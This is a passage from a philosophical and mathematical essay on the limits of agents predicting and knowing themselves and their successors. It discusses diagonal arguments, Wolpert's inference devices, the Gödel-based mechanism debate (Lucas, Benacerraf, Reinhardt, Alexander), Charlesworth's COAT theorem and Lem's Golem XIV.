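Takács adopts the philosopher Victor Gijsbers's view that the whole paradox follows from Turing's theorem on the halting problem. According to Gijsbers, even a disembodied intelligence outside the physical world would fail if it used a method that the agent can also carry out. He seems right that the predictor's location doesn't matter, because `contrarian` runs its own copy of `predict`. An outside predictor avoids the paradox only if it uses a method that the agent cannot run, or does not have time to run.

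The connection with halting is looser. Every program in the example stops, so we can always learn what it returns by running it, and no undecidable question arises. `contrarian` and Turing's proof both use the diagonal argument, which builds an object that runs the proposed method and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. Gödel's first theorem uses a similar construction. But `contrarian` doesn't involve axioms, proofs or an assumption of consistency, so its unpredictability is not a case of incompleteness.

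The same trick works against a procedure that approves or rejects self-modifications, if a candidate change can consult the procedure and reverse its verdict.

### Why simulating oneself takes too long

Even an agent that isn't trying to defy a prediction can run out of time to predict itself. Suppose it has to make a choice at its 1,000th step and tries to find out what it will choose by simulating itself from the start. Simulating one step of a program usually takes several steps, say ten, so the simulation would reach the choice at about step 10,000, too late to predict it. A faster computer doesn't help, because the agent would also reach its choice sooner. Even if simulating each step took only one step, the agent would finish its prediction only as it made the choice.

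Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, considers a computer that could predict its complete state twice as fast as events unfold. After 5 seconds, its memory would represent its memory at 10 seconds, which would represent its memory at 20 seconds, and so on. The memory at 5 seconds would therefore contain an endless series of the computer's future states, at ever longer intervals. Syrakos considers this impossible, unless the computer is idle and its state never changes, because a finite memory cannot hold an infinite amount of information.

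The difficulty is less the amount of information needed than the amount of calculation. One could calculate the entire future of an isolated deterministic computer from its present state. Syrakos's imagined computer, however, would let one skip most of that calculation. If each reading of the memory doubles the time reached, thirty readings go from 5 seconds to about 170 years. Some programs do allow such shortcuts. A program that adds all the whole numbers from 1 to a million and reports whether the total is even needs a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, at once.

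No shortcut works for every program. Suppose a function `fast` could correctly predict the result of any program that stops within T steps, and could do so in at most T/2 steps. A contrarian program that calls `fast` on itself and returns the opposite would take at most a few more than T/2 steps. It would therefore stop within T steps, and `fast` would predict its result wrongly. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this idea in 1965 to prove that some problems require more computing time than others. This is again a diagonal argument that does not use Gödel's theorems, although an agent can run out of time without being contrarian.

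### A program that predicts itself correctly

It would be a mistake to conclude that self-prediction is impossible. Here is a program that manages it:

```
def steady(data):
    print("I will return 1")
    analyse(data)
    return 1
```

If `analyse` always stops, the printed forecast is correct, even if the analysis takes an hour, because the result does not depend on what the analysis finds. The program makes the forecast without simulating itself or predicting those findings. Similarly, a person who has firmly decided to go to the dentist tomorrow can predict that they will go without knowing what they will think about in the waiting room.

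A program can let a forecast of its behavior determine what it does and still be predicted correctly. If we remove "1 −" from `contrarian`, the program calls `predict` on itself and returns the result unchanged, so either possible forecast would be correct. The original `contrarian` makes every forecast wrong only because it both consults the forecast and reverses it.

Syrakos's claim that a computer cannot predict its own future is about its complete future state, down to the last bit. An agent considering a change to itself rarely needs to predict all of that. It may only need to predict whether it will keep a certain file or install an update at midnight, and the answer may be evident from a small part of its code. Whether the agent can find the answer in time depends on how it works and on the question.

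### Wolpert's inference devices

These examples concern programs, and one might hope that some exotic physical device would do better. The physicist David Wolpert showed in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) that part of the limit remains under almost any laws of physics. Let U be the set of all possible histories of a universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U:

- X(u), the setup, which is how somebody has configured the device in the history u, including what question they have put to it;
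- Y(u), the conclusion, which is +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each of the two occurs in at least one history.

Let Γ be any function on U with at least two values, such as tomorrow's weather in Paris. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in all histories with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = +1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each question of the form "Is it γ?", one can set up the device so that its answer is certain to be right. The definition involves neither computation nor speed. It doesn't require the conclusion to come before the event, so it covers measurement and memory as well as prediction.

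No device infers its own conclusion. If Γ is Y and the value is −1, the question becomes "Is your conclusion no?" The setup would have to guarantee that Y(u) = +1 exactly when Y(u) = −1, which is impossible in any history u. The question "Is your conclusion yes?" causes no trouble, because either answer is true.

Wolpert also considered two devices whose setups are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Two such devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions. If they could, device A would have a setup for answering "Is B's conclusion yes?" that makes A's conclusion the same as B's, and device B would have a setup for answering "Is A's conclusion no?" that makes B's conclusion the opposite of A's. Because the setups are independent, some history contains both, and in that history the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different,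 which is impossible.

An agent and a successor that run side by side therefore cannot both be infallible about each other, though the theorem allows one to be infallible about the other. It also allows either to be right nearly always, since the definition requires success in every history with the relevant setup. Wolpert's proofs, which are very short, are again diagonal arguments and do not use incompleteness.

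### Is there a paradox?

Syrakos thinks that philosophers have overstated the importance of this paradox. Suppose there is a row of five dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In the first slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the second, it lets the domino fall. You are asked to predict whether the domino will fall, but you must signal "it will fall" by putting the block in the first slot and "it will stand" by putting it in the second. A correct prediction would require the domino to fall while the block holds it up, or to stand with nothing holding it, and it is no surprise that this is impossible. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that one cannot correctly predict something while acting in a way that makes the prediction false. It does not show that deterministic systems are unpredictable, because each of these systems is completely predictable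 as long as the predictor does not have to interfere with it.

This seems correct, and it rules out using the argument to derive free will, as is often done. Ismael suggests a different explanation, that no part of a universe could know the universe's total state, since there might always be some influence it has not yet encountered. That may well be true of people and planets, but it cannot explain why `predict` fails, because `predict` has the complete text of `contrarian` and needs no other information.

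However, the condition that Syrakos describes is less artificial for an agent than for a row of dominoes, because agents make forecasts in order to act on them. A robot that predicts its battery will run out at three o'clock goes to the charger at two, which makes the prediction false. A forecast that ignores the robot's reaction is conditional, since it describes what would happen if the robot carried on as before. When an agent considers changing itself, most of its useful forecasts are conditional in this way, and the contrarian argument does not apply to them as long as the outcome does not depend on the forecast.

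### Chaos and the "dual horizons"

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly combines two limits, incompleteness and chaos. The argument from chaos is sound but old. Popper had already used a result of Jacques Hadamard's to argue that tiny differences in initial conditions can lead to very large differences later. According to Maynard Smith's review in the London Review of Books, Popper held that one cannot say in general how accurately one must know the present to predict the future with a given accuracy. One can say this when the error grows at a known exponential rate. For example, if a forecaster tolerates an error of 1 degree, the initial error Cε is 0.01 degrees, and the growth rate λ is 0.5 per day, Ganguly's formula gives a horizon of (1/0.5) × log(1/0.01), or about 9.2 days.

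Ganguly also claims that an agent cannot, in general, compute its own horizon, and compares the task to the halting problem. But Ganguly assumes that the error grows at least exponentially, so in the example it must exceed 1 degree soon after day nine, and the agent need not check beyond day ten. An agent that knows λ and C therefore has only a limited period to check, whereas the halting problem is unsolvable because it involves an endless search through time. It may still be hard to check every possible starting state, or to find λ and C for an unfamiliar system.

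Proving the claim would require working in the opposite direction, by constructing for each program an environment whose horizon depends on whether that program halts. Computing horizons would then solve the halting problem. Ganguly's proof sketch contains no such construction. Svozil (2007), by contrast, derives limits on physical prediction by reduction to problems known to be unsolvable.

The step from Gödel's second theorem has a bigger gap. Ganguly notes that the statement that the forecast error stays within bounds for all starting points and all times is a universal claim, and infers from the theorem that a consistent reasoner is not guaranteed to be able to verify such claims. There is indeed no guarantee that it can verify all of them, but the theorem covers only Con(T) and claims that imply it. Ganguly gives no reason to think that the claim about forecasts implies Con(T).

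In a chaotic environment the claim about forecasts is also false, because Ganguly assumes that errors grow exponentially. If a program can check whether a given forecast has failed, as Ganguly's classification of the statement requires, then the reasoner can refute the claim by finding a failure. Gödel's theorem would matter if the claim were true but unprovable. It would be, for example, in an environment where the forecasts stay accurate until a search through all proofs in T finds a contradiction. The agent could not prove in T that its forecasts will always be accurate, but the errors there do not grow, so the difficulty does not come from chaos.

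Ganguly's horizon is therefore a real limit on measurement. Like the limits set by the contrarian program, the computing resources that simulation requires, and Wolpert's theorems, it does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

### Predicting a smarter agent

As a young author, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, but the editor John W. Campbell told him that nobody could write that story. Vinge later used this in arguing that the future becomes unpredictable once there are minds much greater than ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, used chess to argue the underlying point. If you could predict exactly where a much better player would move in every position, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as that player.

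The argument is valid, but it implies only that a weaker player will fail to predict the stronger one's move in some positions. When there is only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. The argument also depends on limited time. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. Someone with its program, a great deal of paper and no talent for chess could in principle work out each of its moves. At one position per second, this would take more than six years for every second that Deep Blue spent searching. The weaker player fails because they cannot do the same work before the clock runs out, not because of incompleteness or the diagonal argument.

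Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, that we can still predict that the better player will win when we cannot predict their moves. A spectator who knows little about chess would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, but can be confident that Kasparov will win. Chess ratings let us quantify this confidence. From the ratings alone, we can calculate that a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%, counting each draw as half a win.

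Sometimes we can even prove the outcome. A king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king within 16 moves from any position where the side with the rook is to move. Someone who knows this, and knows that the side with the rook will play perfectly, can be certain of the result without knowing which moves will lead to it.

These forecasts rely on knowing what the better player is trying to do. If Kasparov might be trying to lose, we can infer very little about the result from his skill. Similarly, an agent that builds a more capable successor can expect it to be good at achieving its goals, but this is reassuring only if the agent has reason to believe those goals are the right ones. Researchers later turned this into a requirement for designing such agents, called the Vingean principle. An agent must base its trust in a smarter successor on abstract reasoning about it, because nobody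 can check each of the successor's actions in advance.

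## What a machine can know about its own program (1951 to 2025)

If an agent trusts its successor because of abstract reasoning, that reasoning needs to be sound. Whether the agent can know that its reasoning is sound depends partly on what it knows about its own program. The question first came up about people, in a debate over whether Gödel's theorems show that the human mind is not a machine.

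### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel compared the truths of mathematics with K, the set of statements that human beings could ever prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out that the human mind has to be idealised for this comparison, because K contains every truth of elementary logic, and most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Everyone in the debate also assumes that K contains nothing false.

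Gödel concluded that at least one of these statements holds:

- No machine lists exactly the statements in K.
- Some mathematical statements are true although not even an idealised human mind could prove them.

To prove this, suppose that a machine lists exactly K. Its output is then the set of theorems of a formal theory, which is consistent because everything in K is true. By the first incompleteness theorem, the theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence of arithmetic. Either this sentence or its negation is true, and neither is in K.

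Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that it can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either belief. He said that if a machine did produce exactly K, we could never be mathematically certain that everything it produced was correct. We would then be machines that cannot fully understand their own functioning, and we might mistake this inability for a sign that our minds are inexhaustible.

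### Lucas's argument and the standard reply

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to have proved that minds are not machines. A consistent machine that does arithmetic corresponds to a formal theory, so it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that we can see that this sentence is true, so we can do something the machine cannot. He compared this to a game in which a mechanist proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add this sentence as an axiom, or even build in a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences for ever, but each enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own.

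The standard reply to Lucas is that all we can see is that the Gödel sentence G is true if the machine is consistent. The machine can prove that too, since a theory T with enough arithmetic proves Con(T) → G. To prove more than the machine can, Lucas has to know that it is consistent.

It can be very hard to find out whether a machine is consistent. Koellner's example is a machine that reasons in PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a certain program never halts, so PA would refute it if it were false. The machine is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether it was true, so nobody could have beaten this machine. To beat every machine, Lucas would need to settle every question of this kind, which no program can do. He would therefore have to assume from the start that minds can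 do more than machines.

Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof that a machine is consistent, but answered that it is reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency. He may well be right, though this shows that the mind is not a machine only if no consistent machine could do the same.

### "Perhaps I cannot ascertain which one"

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what does follow. Benacerraf (1967, reprinted in 2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, considers a person who can prove only true statements, and a machine M whose program the person has in front of them. He derives a contradiction from three assumptions:

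1. The person can prove that M has enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply.
2. The person can prove that they can prove everything M can prove.
3. M can prove everything the person can prove.

The person reasons that everything they can prove is true, so these statements are consistent. By assumption 2, the statements M proves are consistent too. Since the person knows M's program, they can express this conclusion as the arithmetic sentence Con(M). By assumption 3, M can also prove Con(M), so by the second incompleteness theorem M is inconsistent. But M can't be inconsistent, because it proves only what the person can prove, all of which is true.

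Lucas would give up assumption 3, but Benacerraf points out that we could equally well give up one of the others. A person may be a machine whose program is so complicated that they cannot discover which machine they are. They can still assert "I am consistent", as long as they cannot translate this into a sentence about a particular program. Benacerraf adds that winning the game would prove little, because the mechanist is human and can propose only machines that a human can build.

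Lucas replied in *Satan stultified* (reprinted in 2003), agreeing that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), the logician Stewart Shapiro stated Benacerraf's conclusion more carefully: if I am a certain machine, I cannot prove with mathematical certainty that I am, but I may have very good inductive evidence for it. This distinction matters for software because a program can read a file that contains its code and have every ordinary reason to think it is running that code.

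An agent that was not a machine would not be much better off either. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, gives the example of a theory whose axioms are those of ZFC together with every true statement of arithmetic. No program can list these axioms, but the theory can define what it proves, which is enough to prevent it from proving its own consistency.

McCullough also describes an experiment in which a scanner reads a person's beliefs and answers a question for them by flashing a "yes" or "no" light. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes it will, the "yes" light flashes and they are wrong. If they believe it won't, the "no" light flashes and they are also wrong. Someone whose beliefs are all true will therefore have no belief about whether the "no" light will flash, and it will stay off. But if they were certain that all their beliefs are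 true, they could work this out, and concluding that the light will stay off would make it flash.

### Knowing the code or knowing the truthfulness

During the 1980s William Reinhardt made these questions precise in a theory called epistemic arithmetic. It adds to PA a symbol K, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ. The agent knows the axioms of PA and every truth of logic, and the following hold for all φ and ψ:

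- K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). The agent knows what follows from what it knows.
- Kφ → φ. What the agent knows is true.
- Kφ → KKφ. The agent knows what it knows.

The agent also knows that these principles hold. It is a machine if some program lists exactly the sentences it knows.

Reinhardt asked whether such an agent could know that it is a machine, and whether it could know which machine it is. These are different questions, just as someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one.

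Reinhardt proved that the agent cannot know which machine it is, and *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose the agent knows that program number e lists exactly what it knows. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence D that is true exactly when program e does not list D.

1. Since the agent knows its program, it knows that it knows D exactly when D is false.
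2. It reasons: "Suppose D is false. Then I know D. But what I know is true, so D is true. Therefore D is true."
3. The agent has now derived D from things it knows, so it knows D.
4. Program e therefore lists D, which makes D false. But the agent knows nothing false, so this is a contradiction.

In line 2, the agent uses the fact that what it knows is true, so it must know this fact about itself. If the fact held but the agent didn't know it, the proof would stop there.

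Reinhardt conjectured that a machine can consistently know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, so long as it does not know which machine it is. The conjecture remained unproved until Carlson (2000), *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*, proved it using deep theorems about ordinals.

Alexander showed that a machine can also have the opposite combination, knowing which program it is but not that everything it knows is true. For each number e, consider the theory that contains PA, the principles of knowledge apart from Kφ → φ, and, for every sentence, the statement that the agent knows it exactly when program e lists it. From e, we can compute the number of a program that lists the theorems of this theory. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an e for which this program lists exactly what program e lists. A machine that knows just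 the theorems of the theory for this e is program e, and it knows that it is. We can prove from outside that everything it knows is true, but by Reinhardt's theorem the machine cannot know this. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander 2013) carries out the construction in the full language of epistemic arithmetic.

| What a truthful machine knows about itself | Is this possible? | Who showed it |
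|---|---|---|
| That it is truthful, and that it has some program | Yes | Carlson |
| Exactly which program it has | Yes | Alexander |
| Both that it is truthful and which program it has | No | Reinhardt |

Unlike the limits on self-prediction, this limit is a form of incompleteness. Once a machine knows its program, "I know φ" becomes a claim about what that program lists, which is a sentence of arithmetic like □φ. If the machine also knew that everything it knows is true, it would accept □φ → φ for every φ, and by Löb's theorem it would accept every φ. The second row of the table is the natural one for software, since a program can always have a copy of its own text.

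### A believer who trusts its own beliefs

Carlson's machine can know itself to be truthful, which may seem surprising given what logicians call the knower paradox. Suppose a sentence G is true exactly when I do not know G. If I knew G, it would be true, so I would not know it. Hence I do not know G, and G is true. But I have just proved G, so I know it. Benacerraf derives a version of this paradox in an appendix, where he admits that it casts doubt on his own conclusions.

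Carlson's machine avoids the paradox because epistemic arithmetic applies K to sentences, not to their code numbers. The diagonal lemma works only for properties of numbers, so it does not supply the sentence G. Koellner notes that a theory of this kind becomes inconsistent if one turns K into a property of codes. A machine that learns its own program makes much the same change, because it can then replace "I know φ" with "program e lists the code of φ".

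In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz (2025) takes the paradox as a reason to distrust Lucas's argument, which also assumes that we can reason freely about our own mathematical knowledge. The paradox involves no assumption about machines or programs. A reader commented on the post that the problem may lie in truth rather than knowledge. If we replace "I know G" with "G is true and the sky is blue", we can conclude by the same reasoning that the sky is not blue.

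Beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, so Schwarz also considers an agent that merely believes things. Suppose that a program can list its mathematical beliefs and that they are consistent with PA. Let B\* be everything that follows from them in PA. The claim that a sentence follows from the agent's beliefs is then expressible in arithmetic, and it behaves like provability. Löb's theorem gives:

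if B\* contains "if φ follows from my beliefs, then φ", then B\* contains φ.

For example, let φ be the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. An agent may have no view on φ and still want to say that if it believes φ, then φ is true. By the theorem, saying so would commit it to φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the theorem implies that B\* does not contain the statement that the agent's beliefs are consistent. Schwarz thinks that the result also holds for agents whose beliefs no program can list, as long as whenever they believe something, they also believe that they believe it.

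Schwarz inferred from this that nobody can consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. The same reader objected in April 2026 that this does not follow. Somebody whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 can also believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent, because this second belief is about a person and is different from the long sentence of arithmetic that encodes it. Schwarz conceded that the argument has a gap, but still finds it odd that B\* cannot contain the coded sentence. The objection seems right, and it resembles Benacerraf's point. An agent can trust "my beliefs" as long as it does not connect them with a particular formula or program.

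### Why a chain of lone designers must end

An agent can know both what program a different agent runs and that this other agent is truthful. For example, a machine that reasons in ZFC can prove that a machine listing the theorems of PA lists only truths. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) asks what follows when an agent knows both things about an agent it has designed. The answer depends on a way of ranking agents by ordinals.

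Some programs print other programs. We call a program a notation if everything it prints is a notation. We build up the notations starting from programs that print nothing, so a program that prints itself is not a notation. The ordinal of a notation is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the notations it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Its ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Nothing | 0 |
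| P₁ | P₀ | 1 |
| P₂ | P₁ | 2 |
| Q | P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on for ever | ω |
| R | Q | ω + 1 |

An agent has unlimited time to think of programs that it knows to be notations for ordinals. Its level is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs denote. Now suppose a truthful agent X designs an agent Y, and X knows Y's program and knows that Y is truthful.

1. If somebody told Y to spend eternity listing the programs that it knows to be notations, it would produce some list.
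2. X knows Y's program, so X can write a program P that prints this list. X does not have to run Y. It only has to paste Y's text into a general simulator.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything on the list is a notation.
4. X therefore knows that P prints only notations, and hence that P is itself a notation.
5. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than everything on Y's list, which is Y's level. Since X knows that P is a notation, X's level is higher than Y's.

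For example, if Y recognises only P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, its level is ω. The program P prints the same things as Q in the table and has the ordinal ω, so X's level is at least ω + 1.

Counting down through the ordinals always ends, so there can be no endless chain of agents in which each designs the next and knows the next one's program and truthfulness. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) compares this to Darwin's principle that no organism fertilises itself for ever without an occasional cross with another. The theorem also applies to an agent that modifies itself, with X as the agent before the change and Y as the agent after it. If X and Y are the same agent, X's level would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. This also shows that no such agent can know both its own program and its own truthfulness.

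Alexander emphasises that the proof does not rely on Gödel's method of constructing sentences, and the agents' language does not even contain addition and multiplication. He takes the result as evidence against an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines will design more intelligent machines, which will design still more intelligent ones, and so on.

### What the design argument assumes

An agent's level is a poor guide to what most people mean by intelligence. It reflects everything the agent could work out in unlimited time, including what it could learn by studying its own creation. Finding a proof in an hour that would take X a million years does not raise Y's level. Alexander accepts that Y may be faster than X and better at solving practical problems, and suggests "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the measure. Under the theorem, X can also design an endless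 series of better and better agents, all below X. Their levels could be ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, if X's level is at least ω².

The assumption that the designer knows its creation to be truthful is more questionable. Alexander argues that a designer who wants an intelligent creation will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can succeed at this without knowing it. An agent can print an exact copy of itself, and the copy can do the same, without end. If the original is truthful, so are all the copies, and they all have the same level. None of them knows that the next one is truthful, as Alexander points out, so the theorem does not apply.

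An agent could even print every possible program, one after another. The list would include truthful agents of higher levels than its own, but the agent could not show that any particular one of them was truthful. The theorem therefore allows a lone agent to make a higher-level successor, but not to know both the successor's program and that the successor is truthful. Researchers later studied directly whether an agent can prove that its successor reasons soundly.

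The designer X must also know that its creation Y is truthful about notations. No formula of arithmetic expresses the property of being a notation, so if X knows only that Y is right about arithmetic, line 3 of the proof fails. Alexander mentions that logicians have constructed endless descending chains of theories in weaker languages, and replies that agents with general intelligence would understand the stronger language.

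Agents also learn from the world. After X designs Y, Y might read a reliable mathematics book that raises its level above X's. Alexander answers that Y will have made only finitely many observations at any time, so we could tell X about all of them before comparing the two. But this compares Y with a better-informed X, not with the X that designed it. If each agent in a chain learns something new from outside before designing the next, the levels need not fall.

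Alexander allows one exception. Suppose that X and X′ design Y together, each keeping its part of the program secret from the other. If they trust each other, both may know that Y is truthful, but neither knows the whole program. Y's level can then be higher than theirs, though in some cases it is still limited. If a single agent designed both X and X′, and could work out Y's program and truthfulness from theirs, Y's level is below that agent's. Alexander speculates that people could limit how far such agents reproduce by creating only one of them. This would be a weak safeguard, because it would constrain only successors that the agent knows to be truthful.

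This escape depends on secrecy. If X and X′ showed each other their parts, each would know Y's whole program, and both their levels would be higher than Y's. A lone designer could get the same benefit as the pair by including a component from a trusted source without reading it. The proof also does not use the fact that X designed Y. Any agent that learns a truthful agent's program, and knows that the agent is truthful, reaches a higher level than that agent.

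## Whether the argument applies to augmented people (1964 to 2022)

The machines in Reinhardt's and Alexander's theorems know only truths, and they know everything that follows from what they know. People hold some false beliefs and miss some consequences of what they know, but they too may one day raise their own intelligence, with drugs, implants or technology not yet invented. Whether Gödel's theorems limit what such people can foresee depends first on whether the theorems apply to people.

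### What a person would have to be like

Take the sentences of arithmetic that Anna believes. The second incompleteness theorem applies to them only if they form a fixed set with all of these properties:

- A program can list the set.
- The set contains enough arithmetic.
- It is closed under logic, so Anna believes everything that follows from her beliefs.
- It is consistent.

No human's beliefs are closed under logic. Anna may accept every axiom of PA, but some theorems of PA have no proof short enough to read in a lifetime. Like most people, she may well have inconsistent beliefs too. If her beliefs were both inconsistent and closed under logic, she would believe every sentence, including 0 = 1. People who contradict themselves don't usually believe that 0 = 1, because they don't draw every possible conclusion.

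We can avoid this problem by considering everything that follows from Anna's present beliefs, whether or not she has noticed it. If she has only finitely many beliefs, a program can list their consequences. If those consequences are consistent and contain enough arithmetic, they do not include the sentence that expresses their consistency. But we learn little about Anna from this, because tomorrow she may accept a new axiom or give up a belief she finds to be wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit what she can learn this way.

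### Fano and Graziani on self-knowledge

Philosophers who apply Gödel's theorems to the mind usually replace Anna with an ideal mathematician, who makes no mistakes and never dies. Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, ask what justifies this. Human mathematicians will prove only finitely many theorems, and many different programs can produce the same finite set, so the theorems alone don't determine which program, if any, mathematicians are following. Fano and Graziani answer that arithmetic has norms. Any being that grasped the concepts of 2, 4 and addition would realise that 2 + 2 = 4. We can then ask which theorems mathematicians would prove if they followed these norms indefinitely.

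Suppose that a program lists these theorems and that the mathematicians know which program it is. They can then write a formula s that is true of exactly the codes of the sentences they can prove. Fano and Graziani add two principles to arithmetic:

1. If s holds of the code of φ, then φ. In other words, what the mathematicians can prove is true.
2. From a proof of φ, one may infer that s holds of the code of φ.

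These principles lead to a contradiction in much the same way as in Reinhardt's theorem, through a sentence equivalent to "s does not hold of the code of this sentence".

Like Benacerraf, Fano and Graziani conclude that if a program captures our ability in arithmetic, we cannot know with certainty which one it is. We might one day build a machine that fully simulates human intelligence, but we could not be certain we had. They think this has little relevance to psychology and is just another way of saying that human self-knowledge is incomplete. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, puts a similar conclusion more strongly, saying that if a computer does simulate all our mathematical reasoning, we cannot fully grasp how it works.

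Fano and Graziani overlook a third way to avoid the contradiction, which is to give up the first principle. Alexander's machine does this, since it knows its own program but does not know that everything it knows is true. A person could likewise understand every line of their own program and still admit that it might sometimes lead them to a false theorem. An ideal mathematician might find this hard to accept, but real people already know that they make mistakes. The argument rules out only certainty that the program is sound, which is less than Gaifman suggests.

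Schwarz has a more basic doubt. He thinks the paradoxes about knowledge show that our ordinary concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, so no serious philosophical argument can rest on them. If he is right, talk of everything people "can prove" is suspect.

### A theorem for people who make mistakes

In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) argues that Gödel's second theorem does not apply to human thinking even approximately. Applying it requires assuming that people are infallible and reason only by formal rules. Charlesworth cites experiments against both assumptions. For example, when researchers asked people to estimate magnitudes, a third of the answers were wrong by about 30,000%. Mathematicians make mistakes too. Two of them published proofs in 1879 and 1880 that four colours are enough for any map,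 and each proof stood for more than ten years before anyone found the error.

Gödel's theorem fails for a theory with even a single contradiction, whereas many theorems of applied mathematics still give roughly the right answer when their assumptions are slightly false. For example, if a planet's orbit is almost a circle, the formula for a circle gives almost the right length. Charlesworth accepts that PA is consistent, but points out that this does not make the people who use it consistent. Similarly, the rules of chess guarantee that two pieces never stand on the same square, but they do not prevent players from making mistakes.

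Charlesworth therefore looks for a limit that also holds for people who make mistakes. He adopts a criterion from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that a person does not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. By this standard, we would fully understand human thinking only if we had, and understood, a program that always gives the same answers as a human being.

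His result, the COAT theorem, covers anything that takes questions and gives answers, provided that a number can encode each question and each answer. This could be a person, a committee or a computer, and only its first answer to a question counts. At least one of the following is true of it:

- No program accurately simulates its answers.
- There is a particular program about which it cannot correctly answer the question "Does this program ever stop?"

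If a simulation of the person exists, we can construct the troublesome program from it. It is a relative of `contrarian`, the program that does the opposite of what a predictor forecasts:

```
def blind_spot():
    answer = simulate_person("Does blind_spot ever stop?")
    if answer == "It stops":
        while True: pass
```

The program runs forever if the person answers "It stops", and stops if they give any other answer. If they never answer, the simulation never ends, so the program runs forever without the person having said that it will. The proof still works even though the person may be wrong about many other things. It relies on the halting problem but assumes nothing about consistency.

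Charlesworth makes the person choose between two opposite statements about the same program, because asking whether a particular sentence is true would not reveal a blind spot. Somebody who answers "true" to every sentence of arithmetic is right about every true sentence.

Charlesworth concludes that human thinking cannot fully comprehend itself. If no program simulates human thinking, we cannot meet Knuth's criterion. If a program does, we cannot master a certain truth about a variant of that program. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion in the second case seems too strong, because someone can fail a question designed to defeat them and still understand themselves very well. Somebody who reads `blind_spot` can understand what it does and why their answer will be wrong. They can even give the right answer a moment later, since only the first one counts.

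The theorem also restricts what people can say about themselves, not about their successors. A person and their augmented successor would usually answer many questions differently, so each would have a question of their own that they could not answer correctly. The theorem does not prevent either of them from correctly answering the other's question.

### Lem's trap or tunnel

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem wrote about minds that raise their own intelligence. *Summa Technologiae* (Lem 2013), a speculative work first published in Polish in 1964, discusses an "intelligence amplifier" that would do for the mind what a crane does for the muscles. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, reads the book as a utopian project in which humanity takes control of its own evolution.

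Lem argues that people could design a machine cleverer than themselves. He calls it an illusion that the designer's plan would limit the machine's intelligence. Engineers might build an intelligence amplifier as a "black box" and use its answers without knowing how it finds them. We already do something similar when we jump over a ditch, since our brains control the jump in a way we can't describe. Lem mentions Gödel only in passing, when he discusses whether machines can think, and does not use the theorems to argue that amplifying intelligence has unforeseeable effects.

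Lem does connect the two in a later work of fiction, *Imaginary Magnitude*, in which a supercomputer called Golem XIV lectures human beings about how it became more intelligent. According to Golem, a growing mind repeatedly reaches "zones of silence", in which its old abilities fail before new ones have formed. Some minds come out stronger, and others never come out. Golem says a mind cannot know in advance whether it is entering "a trap or a tunnel", because no theory is general enough to cover every mind's passage.

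Golem got through its first zone by dividing itself into a part that would change and a part that would make the change. It also kept a rescue routine meant to revive it if the attempt failed, but realised only afterwards that the routine would not have worked. It calls the situation "Goedelian", because each step up requires richer means than the mind has before taking it.

This is a vivid statement of the foresight claim, but the reasoning has two gaps. First, reaching a stronger theory doesn't require richer means. PA can state Con(PA), and adding it as an axiom takes one line, but PA can't prove that the resulting theory is consistent. Second, even if no theory covers every mind, a particular mind may still be able to find out what will happen to it. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it halts, but anyone can see that a program consisting only of `return 1` does.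 Golem adds that one can demonstrate precisely that no general theory exists, but never gives the demonstration.

### Choosing something one cannot imagine

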